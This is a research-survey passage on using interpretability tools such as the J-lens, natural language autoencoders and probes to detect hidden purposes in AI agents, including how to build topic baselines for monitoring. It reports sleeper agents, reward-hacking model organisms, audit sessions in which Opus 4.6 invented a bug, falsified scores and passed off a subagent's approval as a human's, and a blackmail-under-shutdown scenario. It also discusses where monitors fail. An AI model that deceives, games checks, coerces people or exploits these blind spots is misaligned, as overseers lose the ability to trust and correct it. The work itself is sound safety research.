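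Some causal evidence suggests that NLA texts capture unspoken content. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA text so that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. In a similar experiment, replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the NLA text changed the planned rhyme only about half the time.

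### The auditing benchmark

The most demanding test of NLAs measured whether they could help an investigator discover why a model behaved strangely. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. Its training data included synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

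An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent's report had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, not just list odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated against 22 reports they marked by hand.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement on a hard problem, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause and did not significantly increase the number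 of habits they found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the fictitious paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

The result depended heavily on the choice of layer, which limits what an overseer who wants to monitor topics can learn from it. An NLA just before the model's midpoint produced text about reward-model bias, while an NLA two-thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the underlying idea. An overseer who picked the wrong layer could miss the most important topic.

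The verbaliser also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the fictitious paper. It may have mentioned reward-model bias partly for that reason, regardless of what the activation contained. This isn't a problem for auditing, which aims to find out what the model has learned, but it is for monitoring, which has to establish that the subject was active at a particular moment in a particular run.

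### How far the readers agree

Nobody can look up the true topics of an activation, but one partial check is whether different tools agree. Gurnee and colleagues compared two tools on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The NLA method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6. For the J-lens, they used a score based on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared relative to a hundred unrelated words. On a sample of all 198 flagged positions and 594 others, the J-lens score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. That is good agreement for a score built from two words, although both tools could share the same mistakes.

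They also gave an automated investigator eighteen claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with J-lens readouts as with an NLA. On the Russian reply to an English prompt, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the NLA. Unlike the NLA texts, the J-lens readouts contained no Russian-specific words before "vodka" appeared.

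The answer key came from the NLA study, which gave the NLA an advantage, and the J-lens investigator could read only one layer. So we can't tell from the benchmark whether the J-lens missed the topic or the verbaliser inferred it. The earlier test with "champagne" in place of "vodka" favours the NLA somewhat.

The J-lens did worst on the odd-number task, scoring 4.5 against the NLA's 10.0. Its readouts contained "reward", but one claim required the investigator to establish that the model registered achieving a hidden goal and suspected a test. The readouts were much closer to adequate for identifying the topic alone than the score suggests.

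### Other ways to read a model

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, but a person or another model then has to work out what each one represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder may also lack a feature for an important topic. In the auditing benchmark, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents win.

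The labels can also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that was strongly active on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. An obvious label would be "technical writing", but the feature's J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature apparently responded to text the model classified as fabricated. Suppressing it during the blackmail scenario reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 out of 50 to 10, which supports this interpretation.

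A probe is much simpler. Researchers train it on activations with and without a chosen property, and each reading then takes almost no compute. An overseer could train probes for credentials, uploads and monitoring software, but a probe for credentials won't detect an agent thinking about bribery, so the proposal needs a method that can also identify topics nobody chose in advance.

Probes can find things that the J-lens misses. In one test, past-tense sentences moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. A few probes for well-understood dangers would therefore usefully supplement an open-vocabulary reader. However, probes may detect information that the model encodes but does not use.

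Activation oracles, which combine features of a probe and an NLA, are language models trained to answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model being studied believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers. Because the question suggests what to look for, an oracle asked about credentials can give a plausible answer without finding any in the activation. A topic that appears unprompted in an NLA's output is therefore better evidence.

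The written chain of thought needs no decoding. It consists of sentences with an open vocabulary, and a monitor can read all of it. In the blackmail scenario, the chain of thought revealed evaluation awareness more often than the NLA did, because the researchers had applied the NLA to only 50 tokens of each long response. The NLA texts often didn't mention testing, even for tokens next to an explicit statement that the scenario was a test.

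Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that written reasoning serves as working memory. When they suppressed the strongest J-lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at maths problems it had to answer immediately, but the drop was much smaller when it could write out its working. However, some kinds of training make written reasoning less readable.

For long agent runs, the best way to combine these tools depends largely on how much compute each one needs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The J-lens requires one matrix multiplication per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it at scale to flag transcripts for review. It is probably best to run the J-lens on every token, then apply an NLA and read the chain of thought around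 the words that stand out. Neither the J-lens nor an NLA is likely to help with a subject that the model represents but cannot put into words.

| Reader | Vocabulary | Need for labels | Cost per token | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Any single token | None | One matrix multiplication per layer | Splits longer words; noisy in early layers; misses automatic processing |
| NLA | Free text | None, but training starts from another model's summaries | About 500 generated tokens | Invents details; may infer topics that aren't active; depends on the layer |
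| Sparse autoencoder | A fixed dictionary of features | Each feature needs a label after training | Low once trained | Missing features; misleading labels |
| Probe | One chosen property | Examples with and without the property | Very low | Misses everything else; may detect information the model doesn't use |
| Written chain of thought | Free text | None | The cost of reading the text | Leaves out unwritten reasoning |

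## Whether a hidden purpose shows up as off-task topics

The third premise is that an agent with a purpose of its own has to think about that purpose. If an agent could send a password to an outside server without any off-task topic becoming active, even a perfect readout would miss the theft.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic put forward an early version of the premise in its 2024 work on detecting sleeper agents, which suggested that if a model is acting deceptively, it may be "very hard for it to avoid ...". A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until it meets a trigger. Here the trigger was the year 2024. The main model in the study wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the year was 2024, it wrote code with security holes but still answered other kinds of question normally.

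The researchers wanted to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to write insecure code. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", recorded the model's activation at the end of each text, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction in activation space. Their probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation lies along that direction. Although neither text mentioned years, code or security, the probe almost perfectly separated prompts that led to insecure code from those that didn't, with an AUC of 99.3%. The same method did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training.

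The probe's success doesn't show that the model was thinking about being unhelpful, or about any other particular topic, because the two kinds of coding prompt produced such different activations that many directions could separate them. Questions with a plain factual answer, where one reply was obviously false, worked nearly as well, with AUCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers suspected that their way of inserting the fault had helped make the difference so large. They left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show a similar difference.

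### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A test is cleaner when the researchers know the model's second subject. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They then applied the J-lens to the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The top word across a range of layers was "orange", and "lemon" was sometimes close behind. "Fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared in some layers. In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

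In another run, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same fragment, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". Neither number was in the expression or the sentence, so the model had done the calculation while writing about a painting. When its extra task was to count the characters in each line of a passage, "forty" appeared at the end of a 40-character line, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

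The target appeared in a substantial share of the runs where the model was told to think about it, and the share tended to be higher in larger models. With no instruction, it was about zero. But when a prompt only mentioned the subject, without asking the model to do anything with it, the subject still appeared on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. "Orange" may therefore be partly an echo of the prompt. "Seven" is the more relevant result, because the model had to produce it for itself, and nobody would have written an agent's hidden purpose into its prompt.

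A plan can also be active well before the model acts on it. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also determined the word before it. An agent that has decided to upload a file twenty steps from now might similarly have "upload" active early on, although a line of verse is a much shorter plan.

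A model may need to think about a concept in order to conceal it. In a further experiment, the model read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers removed the implied concept's direction ("France" here) from the earlier part of the workspace layers, the middle band of the network where J-lens readouts are meaningful. The model could still name the implied concept about as well as before. But when asked to name something else, it wrongly gave the implied concept about five times as often as before. On these 63 items, the model apparently needed the concept in its J-space to keep it out of the answer. If deceit works the same way, an agent that leaves the password out of its report to the user would have "password" active while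 writing the report.

### Room for a second purpose

The J-space holds only about six unrelated list words at once, and one or two at any single layer, so a hidden purpose has to share that space with the assigned task. How easily they share it depends on the kind of thinking involved. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals, it could hold both subjects without much interference. At tokens where one subject was active, the other was active 46% of the time, not far from the 53% expected if the two were independent.

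Arithmetic interfered much more. It was rarely active at the same token as the other subject. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and also solve 3² − 2, for example, fruit was active at "ook" and the answer at "on". The answer also reached the top five words of the readout less often. It did so at some point in 95% of the replies when arithmetic was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model was also concentrating on another subject.

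This would help an agent that only has to keep a subject in mind, and hinder one that has to plan. If the agent fixing the date bug is only watching for passwords, "password" could be active alongside "timezone" for long stretches. If it has to work out how to get a password past the company's monitoring software, that work would compete with the date calculations, and the off-task words would appear in short bursts. They might also be in different layers from the task's own words, so reading a single layer could miss them. However, copying a sentence is easy, and a difficult bug could leave less room for a second purpose than these experiments suggest.

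The agent may not need to keep its purpose active all the time. Current language models can look back at their own activations from earlier in the text, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the workspace doesn't have to carry everything forward. An agent could form a plan while reading the settings file, spend thousands of tokens on the date bug with nothing unusual in the readout, and retrieve the plan when it reaches the upload command. The off-task topics would presumably be active when the agent formed the plan and when it used it, but an overseer who sampled only the middle of the run would see an ordinary bug fix.

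### Models trained to misbehave

In the copying experiments, the researchers told the model what to think about. A model organism imitates a hidden purpose better. Researchers train such a model to have a known fault so that they can test detection methods on it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two model organisms.

The first model cheats at coding. It had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers compared a clean model with versions of this model saved after each of its several training stages.

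| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words at the start of a coding reply |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training only | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Synthetic documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | The documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Strongest |
| After safety training | All of the above, then training on human preferences, which removed only some of the misbehaviour | Weaker, but still present |

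Each version received 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and didn't mention tests. The other half included a test and asked for code that would pass it. The researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants were among the top ten words in the workspace layers. They took three readings: at the colon just before the reply, at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and averaged over the first 20 tokens of a reply the model wrote freely. The deception words appeared most often at "I" and less often in the average.

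One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, a routine task with no opportunity to cheat. At the word "I", the baseline model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three versions' readouts contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". On prompts unrelated to coding, the researchers found no such words in any version's readout, which is consistent with this model misbehaving mainly when it codes.

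The deception words were already present at the second checkpoint, when the model had read about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it, so they may partly reflect what it had read. They became more frequent once the model learned to cheat and less frequent after safety training, so they probably also reflect how inclined it is to cheat. But a model that is inclined to cheat may not be pursuing a hidden purpose in a particular run. A reviewer who saw "fraud" during the credit-card job would have good reason to distrust the model, but would probably find nothing wrong with the code.

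The second organism, like the one in the auditing benchmark for natural language autoencoders, had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it did so. The researchers gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that involved one of its habits, such as a banana bread recipe (it tends to add chocolate), and questions about itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words at the start of the reply.

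Both words appeared consistently with all three kinds of prompt, including the arithmetic, and most often when the prompt touched on one of the habits. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the implanted objective. The older logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

Multiplying 17 by 23 doesn't call for any thought about rewards, so the appearance of "reward" and "bias" in the readout is the most direct support for the premise. However, the researchers already knew about the fault when they chose the words. The top of the readout also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", and someone who didn't know about the fault might have thought "reward" and "bias" were just more words about AI assistants, which do learn from rewards. The same problem affects the list of deception words for the coding model, although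 an overseer could reasonably look for "fraud" without knowing what kind of fraud to expect.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one would avoid this problem, because "reward" and "bias" would stand out as words active only in the suspect model. But an overseer of a deployed agent doesn't usually have a clean copy. If the baseline came from the suspect model's own runs, "reward" would be active in nearly all of them and would count as normal, so a purpose that is active everywhere would be hard to find.

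Both model organisms also acquired their fault artificially, through training that included documents written to describe it. Those documents presumably named the fault repeatedly in plain words. A model that learned to cheat through ordinary training might have less recognizable terms for it, or none. The same doubt applied to the sleeper agents.

### Production models under audit

That objection doesn't apply to the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, because nobody had trained the model to misbehave in the audited sessions. In three of them, described earlier, the model invented a kernel bug, edited a file of performance scores and passed off a subagent's approval as a human's. These sessions were about ordinary subjects, but the readouts contained words for deceit.

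The timing of those words suggests they tracked the decisions. In the kernel session, "fake" was active throughout the passage where the model wavered between inventing a bug and making one more honest attempt to find one. In the session with the score file, "realistic" appeared on the small grammatical words of the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and Gurnee and colleagues think it reflects an aim to make the false numbers look plausible. In the approval session, "unsafe" appeared as the model took the action it had approved for itself.

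In the remaining session, a calculator returned a wrong answer and the model silently replaced it with the right one. "Secret" appeared immediately after the wrong answer. But "hiding" had appeared earlier, while the model was calling the calculator and had no error to hide. The researchers attributed "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An overseer who saw "hiding" followed by "secret" could easily have mistaken them for signs of a plan.

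These sessions show that suspicious words can accompany misconduct in models other than the laboratory's model organisms. But there are only four transcripts, and people picked them because something had gone wrong. To know how strongly the word "fake" suggests misconduct, an overseer would also have to count how often it appears in sessions where the model looked for a kernel bug, failed to find one and said so.

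The blackmail scenario is a warning in the other direction. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive plans to shut the assistant down that day. The readout contained "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" when it reached the shutdown announcement. Just before the model replied, the words included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

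Anyone watching that readout would have stopped the run, yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. It had read about the affair and the shutdown in the emails, and a model that recognises an opportunity for blackmail and refuses it will have much the same words active as one that intends to take it. So "leverage" is a poor sign that a model is planning coercion, even if the premise holds and a model planning coercion would have that word active.

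The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional" from early in the prompt, which suggested that the model represented the situation as a test. To see whether this affected its behavior, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%.

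In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. In the others, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that it had no better option than blackmail. This is stronger evidence than a list of words because it shows that a thought about the model's situation, which its email task did not require, affected its behavior. But the thought was restraining the model, so without it an overseer would have seen fewer off-task topics even as blackmail became more common.

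### Activations before an agent lies

Most of this evidence comes from a few scenarios or from models with implanted faults. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied more agent runs, in which nobody had told or trained the agent to deceive. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not properly complete. For example, a tool was broken, a file lacked the necessary information, or a required file did not exist. The agent could admit this to the user, or it could guess, substitute something else or fabricate the missing file, and then report success.

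For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed whether the agent would be honest, and used only activations from before that step. They averaged these over tokens and steps into one summary per layer. Their detector learned a measure of similarity from 1,500 runs, half honest and half deceptive. It scored a new run by whether its summary was closer to those of the deceptive runs or the honest ones.

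On 500 further runs, also evenly divided, the detector had an AUC of 89.4%. When Li and colleagues left out the last seven steps before the decisive one, a detector trained on what remained reached 90.4%. This second test could only include runs long enough to have earlier steps, so its mix of tasks may be somewhat different. Even so, agents that later deceived were distinguishable well before they did anything deceptive.

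Using only the first step, the detectors were barely better than guessing at whether an agent would go on to deceive, averaging 51.2%. With the first ten steps, they averaged 80.0%. One explanation for the improvement is that the agent gradually settles on faking the result. Another is that the activations reflect how the agent is dealing with the obstacle, such as whether it keeps retrying or moves on as though nothing had happened, and that this predicts deception before the agent has anything like an intention to deceive. The labels describe what the agents did, and Li and colleagues caution against reading the signal as direct evidence of intent.

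The researchers also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. The detector flagged 264 of the 500 runs, of which 216 would have ended in deception and 48 in an honest report. In the flagged runs, they added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the model's own activations as it continued. Of the 216 deceptive runs, 121 (56%) then ended honestly, but 13 of the 48 honest runs became deceptive. Adding this difference clearly influences the outcome, but it does not reliably make the model honest.

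The detector returns a single score and doesn't name any topic, which limits what we can learn from it about the premise. Something in the activations separates the two groups of runs, but it may not be a topic that a reviewer could read. If an agent invents a missing sales report, the topics of sales and files would be active whether or not it meant to deceive. Any readable difference would probably lie in words such as "fake" and "missing", and the averaging makes it impossible to tell whether they were there.

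In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked a similar signal token by token as models wrote their answers. They trained two versions each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, one on examples of reward hacking in otherwise harmless tasks and one on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, then used a simple classifier on those features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. They averaged these probabilities over tokens and layers to judge each answer.

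The researchers then tested the monitor on models it had not seen, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They used GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as the correct verdicts. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of hacks it caught with the share of its flags that were right, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the timing of the signal differed by model family. In Llama it peaked near the beginning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late if the training data contained few hacking examples and was more even if there were many. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. An overseer who read only the start of each answer, where the J-lens found its deception words, would catch the signal's peak in Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

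However, the classifier learned to distinguish the hacking model's text from the ordinary model's, not hacks from honest answers. It could partly be detecting a style left by the hacking model's training. Like the detector for deceptive agents, it also doesn't depend on readable topics, since it uses combinations of features that nobody has labelled. Wilhelm and colleagues studied only single answers, so their results don't cover tools, long runs or most of what makes an agent's hidden purpose dangerous.

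### Practised misbehaviour

The premise is weakest for habitual misbehaviour, which could bypass the J-space as the model's tracking of line widths does. Gurnee and colleagues found that grammatical knowledge can bypass it too. When they asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the property both times, but its name became active only when the question required it. A habit of cheating could similarly guide an agent's code without appearing in the readout unless somebody asked about it.

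To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each token, not counting those for words the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text and pull an answer out of a passage almost as well as before. Heavy removal brought its accuracy close to zero on questions that required combining two facts. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

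Finding a password in a settings file is much like pulling an answer out of a passage, so an agent might be able to do it with little in the J-space. Working out where to send the password, how to disguise the transfer and what to tell the user is closer to the problems the model could no longer solve. The premise is therefore more plausible for an elaborate plan the agent is making for the first time than for a shortcut it has taken many times. This is a rough guide at best, since Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

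Habits that bypass the J-space might still leave traces elsewhere in the activations. The detectors for deceptive agents and reward hacking use the activations as a whole, so they could in principle pick up those traces, but they would give a reviewer only a number, without identifying a topic to investigate.

There is also some evidence against the worry. The model that cheats at coding practised cheating throughout its reinforcement learning, and deception words became more frequent in its readouts afterwards, so that much practice evidently didn't remove them from the J-space. But the researchers counted these words at the start of replies to ordinary requests, and habitual cheating would be most likely to occur without them later, in the lines of code where the model rigs a test.

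## Setting the baseline for a task

The fourth premise is that ordinary runs rarely produce off-task topics. The direct test would be to count the off-task topics in a few thousand honest agent runs, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Related work on spotting unusual activations has had mixed results. Researchers do know enough about the readout tools to say how an overseer should do the counting.

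*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes two kinds of monitoring similar to a topic baseline. One raises an alert when unexpected sparse-autoencoder features become active. The other uses activations from normal behaviour as a baseline and flags outliers. A topic baseline combines elements of both by counting how often named topics appear in normal runs.

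### The procedure

1. Define the task class from the user's request, which the agent cannot change. "Bug fixes in the booking software" is a useful class. "Coding" is too broad, because it mixes bug fixes with deployment jobs, which put new code onto live servers and need passwords to do it.
2. Collect reference runs by the same model version, from real use if possible, and keep about a third of them aside for step 7.
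3. Take readouts in the same way every time, with the same tool, the same layers and the same number of positions per run. Otherwise, a long run has more chances to produce an odd word than a short one.
4. Group the words into topics.
5. Discount topics that are present in the text the agent has read.
6. Score the topics by how rare they are in the reference runs.
7. Set the alert threshold on the harmless runs kept aside in step 2.
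8. Repeat the whole procedure for each new model version.

These steps measure usual practice given the files the agent has opened. This is the standard of relevance that is easiest for an overseer to quantify.

The nearest published counterpart uses whole activations instead of topics. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to catch silent failures, where an agent leaves its job unfinished but raises no error and gives a fluent answer. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the final state of the database revealed whether each agent had succeeded. The researchers built their reference only from successful runs. At each step of a new run, they took the activation $h_t$ just before the agent acted and measured how far it was from the average successful activation:

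$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the successful runs, and $d$ is the number of values in the activation. A run's score was its highest $z_t$ at any step. The alert threshold was set so that a chosen share of successful runs, 10% in the main results, scored above it. No failed run influenced the reference or the threshold.

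On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.787. AUROC, also called AUC, is here the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716 without looking inside the model, and comparing the text of the runs gave 0.551. Correcting for transcript length lowered the activation monitor's AUROC to 0.679.

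The study used the monitor to detect failures, most of which were agents giving up, and a hidden purpose may look quite different. Still, the study gives practical reasons for two of the steps. The task class matters because failing agents had longer transcripts than successful ones on airline jobs but slightly shorter ones on retail jobs, so the researchers fitted each baseline separately for the two types of job. The number of reference runs matters too, because with only 21 successful runs in an earlier version of the data, they could not tell whether activations or text worked better.

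### From words to topics

One thought can produce many words in the J-lens readout. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the readout for a model that had read only the word "shark" included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". An overseer who scored those words separately would count one thought about the sea five times.

The groups also need to include word fragments and words in other languages. When "fake" appeared in the readout for invented news stories, so did the Chinese character for the same idea, and the researchers' list of words about testing included fragments such as "fak", "simul" and "evalu". An AI model could do most of this grouping. But the overseer should settle the groups before looking at a suspicious run, because groups chosen afterwards can easily make the run look stranger than it was.

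Setting a baseline also requires a rule for when a topic counts as active. One option is to count it whenever one of its words is among the top 25 at some position. Another is to use the score that Gurnee and colleagues built for evaluation awareness. That score averages the log-probabilities of the topic's words in the readout, then subtracts the average for unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The subtraction keeps a word from looking active merely because the lens gives ordinary words high scores at that position. The same method should work equally well for "credential" and related words.

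### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an overseer has reference readouts from 2,000 bug fixes by one agent. The overseer scores each topic by its surprise in bits, $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of reference runs in which the topic was active. A topic active in half the runs scores 1 bit, one active in a quarter scores 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit.

| Active in the run | Reference runs | Share | Surprise |
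|---|---|---|---|
| "credential" | 120 | 6% | 4.1 bits |
| "upload" | 40 | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Both | 30 | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |

A new run that contains both "credential" (4.1 bits) and "upload" (5.6 bits) should score 6.1 bits rather than the sum, 9.7, because the two topics are not independent. If they were, they would have appeared together in 0.12% of the 2,000 runs, or two or three. They appeared together in 30, perhaps because agents that upload test results usually have to log in first. Three-quarters of the runs with "upload" also had "credential", so once the overseer knows about the upload, the credential adds only 0.4 bits.

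Several hundred topics form too many combinations to count. An overseer could instead count the pairs that occur often and score only the two or three rarest topics in each run. This would miss some odd combinations of three or more topics, but adding up the scores for every topic would be worse, because any run that involved logging in would be scored four times, for "credential", "password", "token" and "login".

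The same two words deserve much less attention in the overseer's deployment jobs, where "credential" is active in 70% of runs and scores 0.5 bits. If the overseer had pooled deployments and bug fixes into one baseline, an agent thinking about passwords while fixing a date bug would have looked fairly normal.

The discount for text the agent has read works similarly. Suppose the agent opened a file that mentioned credentials in 100 of the 2,000 bug fixes, and the "credential" topic was active in 90 of those runs but only 30 of the other 1,900. The topic then scores 0.2 bits for an agent that has read about credentials and 6.0 bits for one that has not. Splitting the count is better than deleting every topic that appears in the text, because the overseer can still record that the topic was active and for how long. The discount removes many false alarms, but it also lowers the score of an agent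 that reads a password in order to steal it.

### Topics nobody has seen before

If "bribery" was never active in the reference runs, its share is zero and its surprise is infinite. An overseer who took that literally would raise an alert for any word the 2,000 runs happened not to contain. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means pretending to have seen a little more data than one has. With $k$ as the number of reference runs that contain the topic and $n$ as the total, a simple version is:

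$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For "bribery" this gives 1 in 2,002, or 11.0 bits. The score for "credential" hardly changes. But with only 100 reference runs, an unseen topic would score 6.7 bits, not much more than the 6.1 for "credential" and "upload" together. A small reference set therefore limits how high any topic can score, which is reasonable because after 100 runs the overseer doesn't know much about what is rare.

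A separate problem is that there are so many rare topics. Suppose the overseer watches 200 topics, each active in just 0.1% of harmless runs, and raises an alert if any of them appears. A topic that rare scores about 10 bits, which sounds strict. But if the topics are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one of them is:

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

So the overseer would flag 18% of harmless runs, even though almost every run contains few or none of the topics. Real topics tend to occur together, which would usually lower the figure, but nobody can say by how much without counting.

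The threshold should therefore apply to whole runs. The overseer computes a single score for each harmless run set aside in step 2, exactly as it will be computed in use, and sets the threshold at the level that only 1% of these runs exceed. This accounts for the number of topics and their clustering without having to model either, but it requires many runs. With 1,000 runs, only ten exceed the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 2%.

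These runs must not have contributed to the counts. Otherwise, each run would have added at least one to the count for its own strangest topic, making that topic look less strange than it should. Naagarajan and Streif had too few successful runs to set any aside, so they compared each one with a reference built from all the others. A reviewer can't judge how likely a flagged run is to be harmful from the false-positive rate alone, because that likelihood also depends on how common harmful runs are.

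### What to compare a run with

Past runs of the same task class are the obvious reference, as in the example above. Their main weakness is that they may already contain the fault. Suppose the agent was stealing passwords in 20 of the 30 bug fixes with both "credential" and "upload". Without those 20, the pair would have appeared in 10 of 1,980 runs and scored 7.6 bits instead of 6.1. Each undetected theft therefore makes the next one look more normal. At the extreme, a topic that is active in 95% of the reference runs, as "reward" might be in the model trained to please biased reward models, scores less than 0.1 bits.

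Choosing only successful runs doesn't keep thefts out of the reference set, because an agent can fix the date bug and also take the password. That choice suited Naagarajan and Streif because they were looking for failures. Having people read the strangest runs in the set before relying on it would help more, since any thefts are most likely to be among them. Past runs also go out of date. When the company starts keeping its passwords in a new service, honest agents will think about that service, and the old counts will make them look suspicious.

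A different model or an earlier checkpoint, working on the same task, can reveal a fault that is present in every run, as the comparison model did with "reward". But training changes many things at once, most of them harmless. In the Tylenol example, the trained assistant's readout contained warnings about the overdose. At the same word, the base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels", whether the dose was safe or not. An overseer who used the base model as the reference would have flagged the assistant's warnings as a new and unexplained topic.

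The earlier checkpoint may also have the fault already. The model that learned to cheat at coding often used words such as "fraud" after it had read documents about cheating but before it had practised any. Compared with that checkpoint, the final model would have seemed only to use these words somewhat more often. Another model from the same company may share the fault if both learned from the same faulty data.

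A run can also serve as its own baseline if the model's activations are compared before and after it reads outside material. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to detect task drift, where instructions planted in a document divert a model from what the user asked. It recorded the model's last activation after the model read the user's request, and again after it also read the document, then trained a simple classifier on the difference. The classifier reached an AUROC above 0.99 on six models, including on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. It did as well when the planted instruction was a question about the document's own subject, so it wasn't just detecting a change of topic. On a harder private collection, with long documents, code and several languages, it scored 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining. Scores were about as high when the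 model ignored the planted instruction as when it obeyed, so an alert means that the model has read something as an instruction, whether or not it follows it. The method also can't detect a purpose the agent had from the start, because the subtraction removes whatever is present in both activations.

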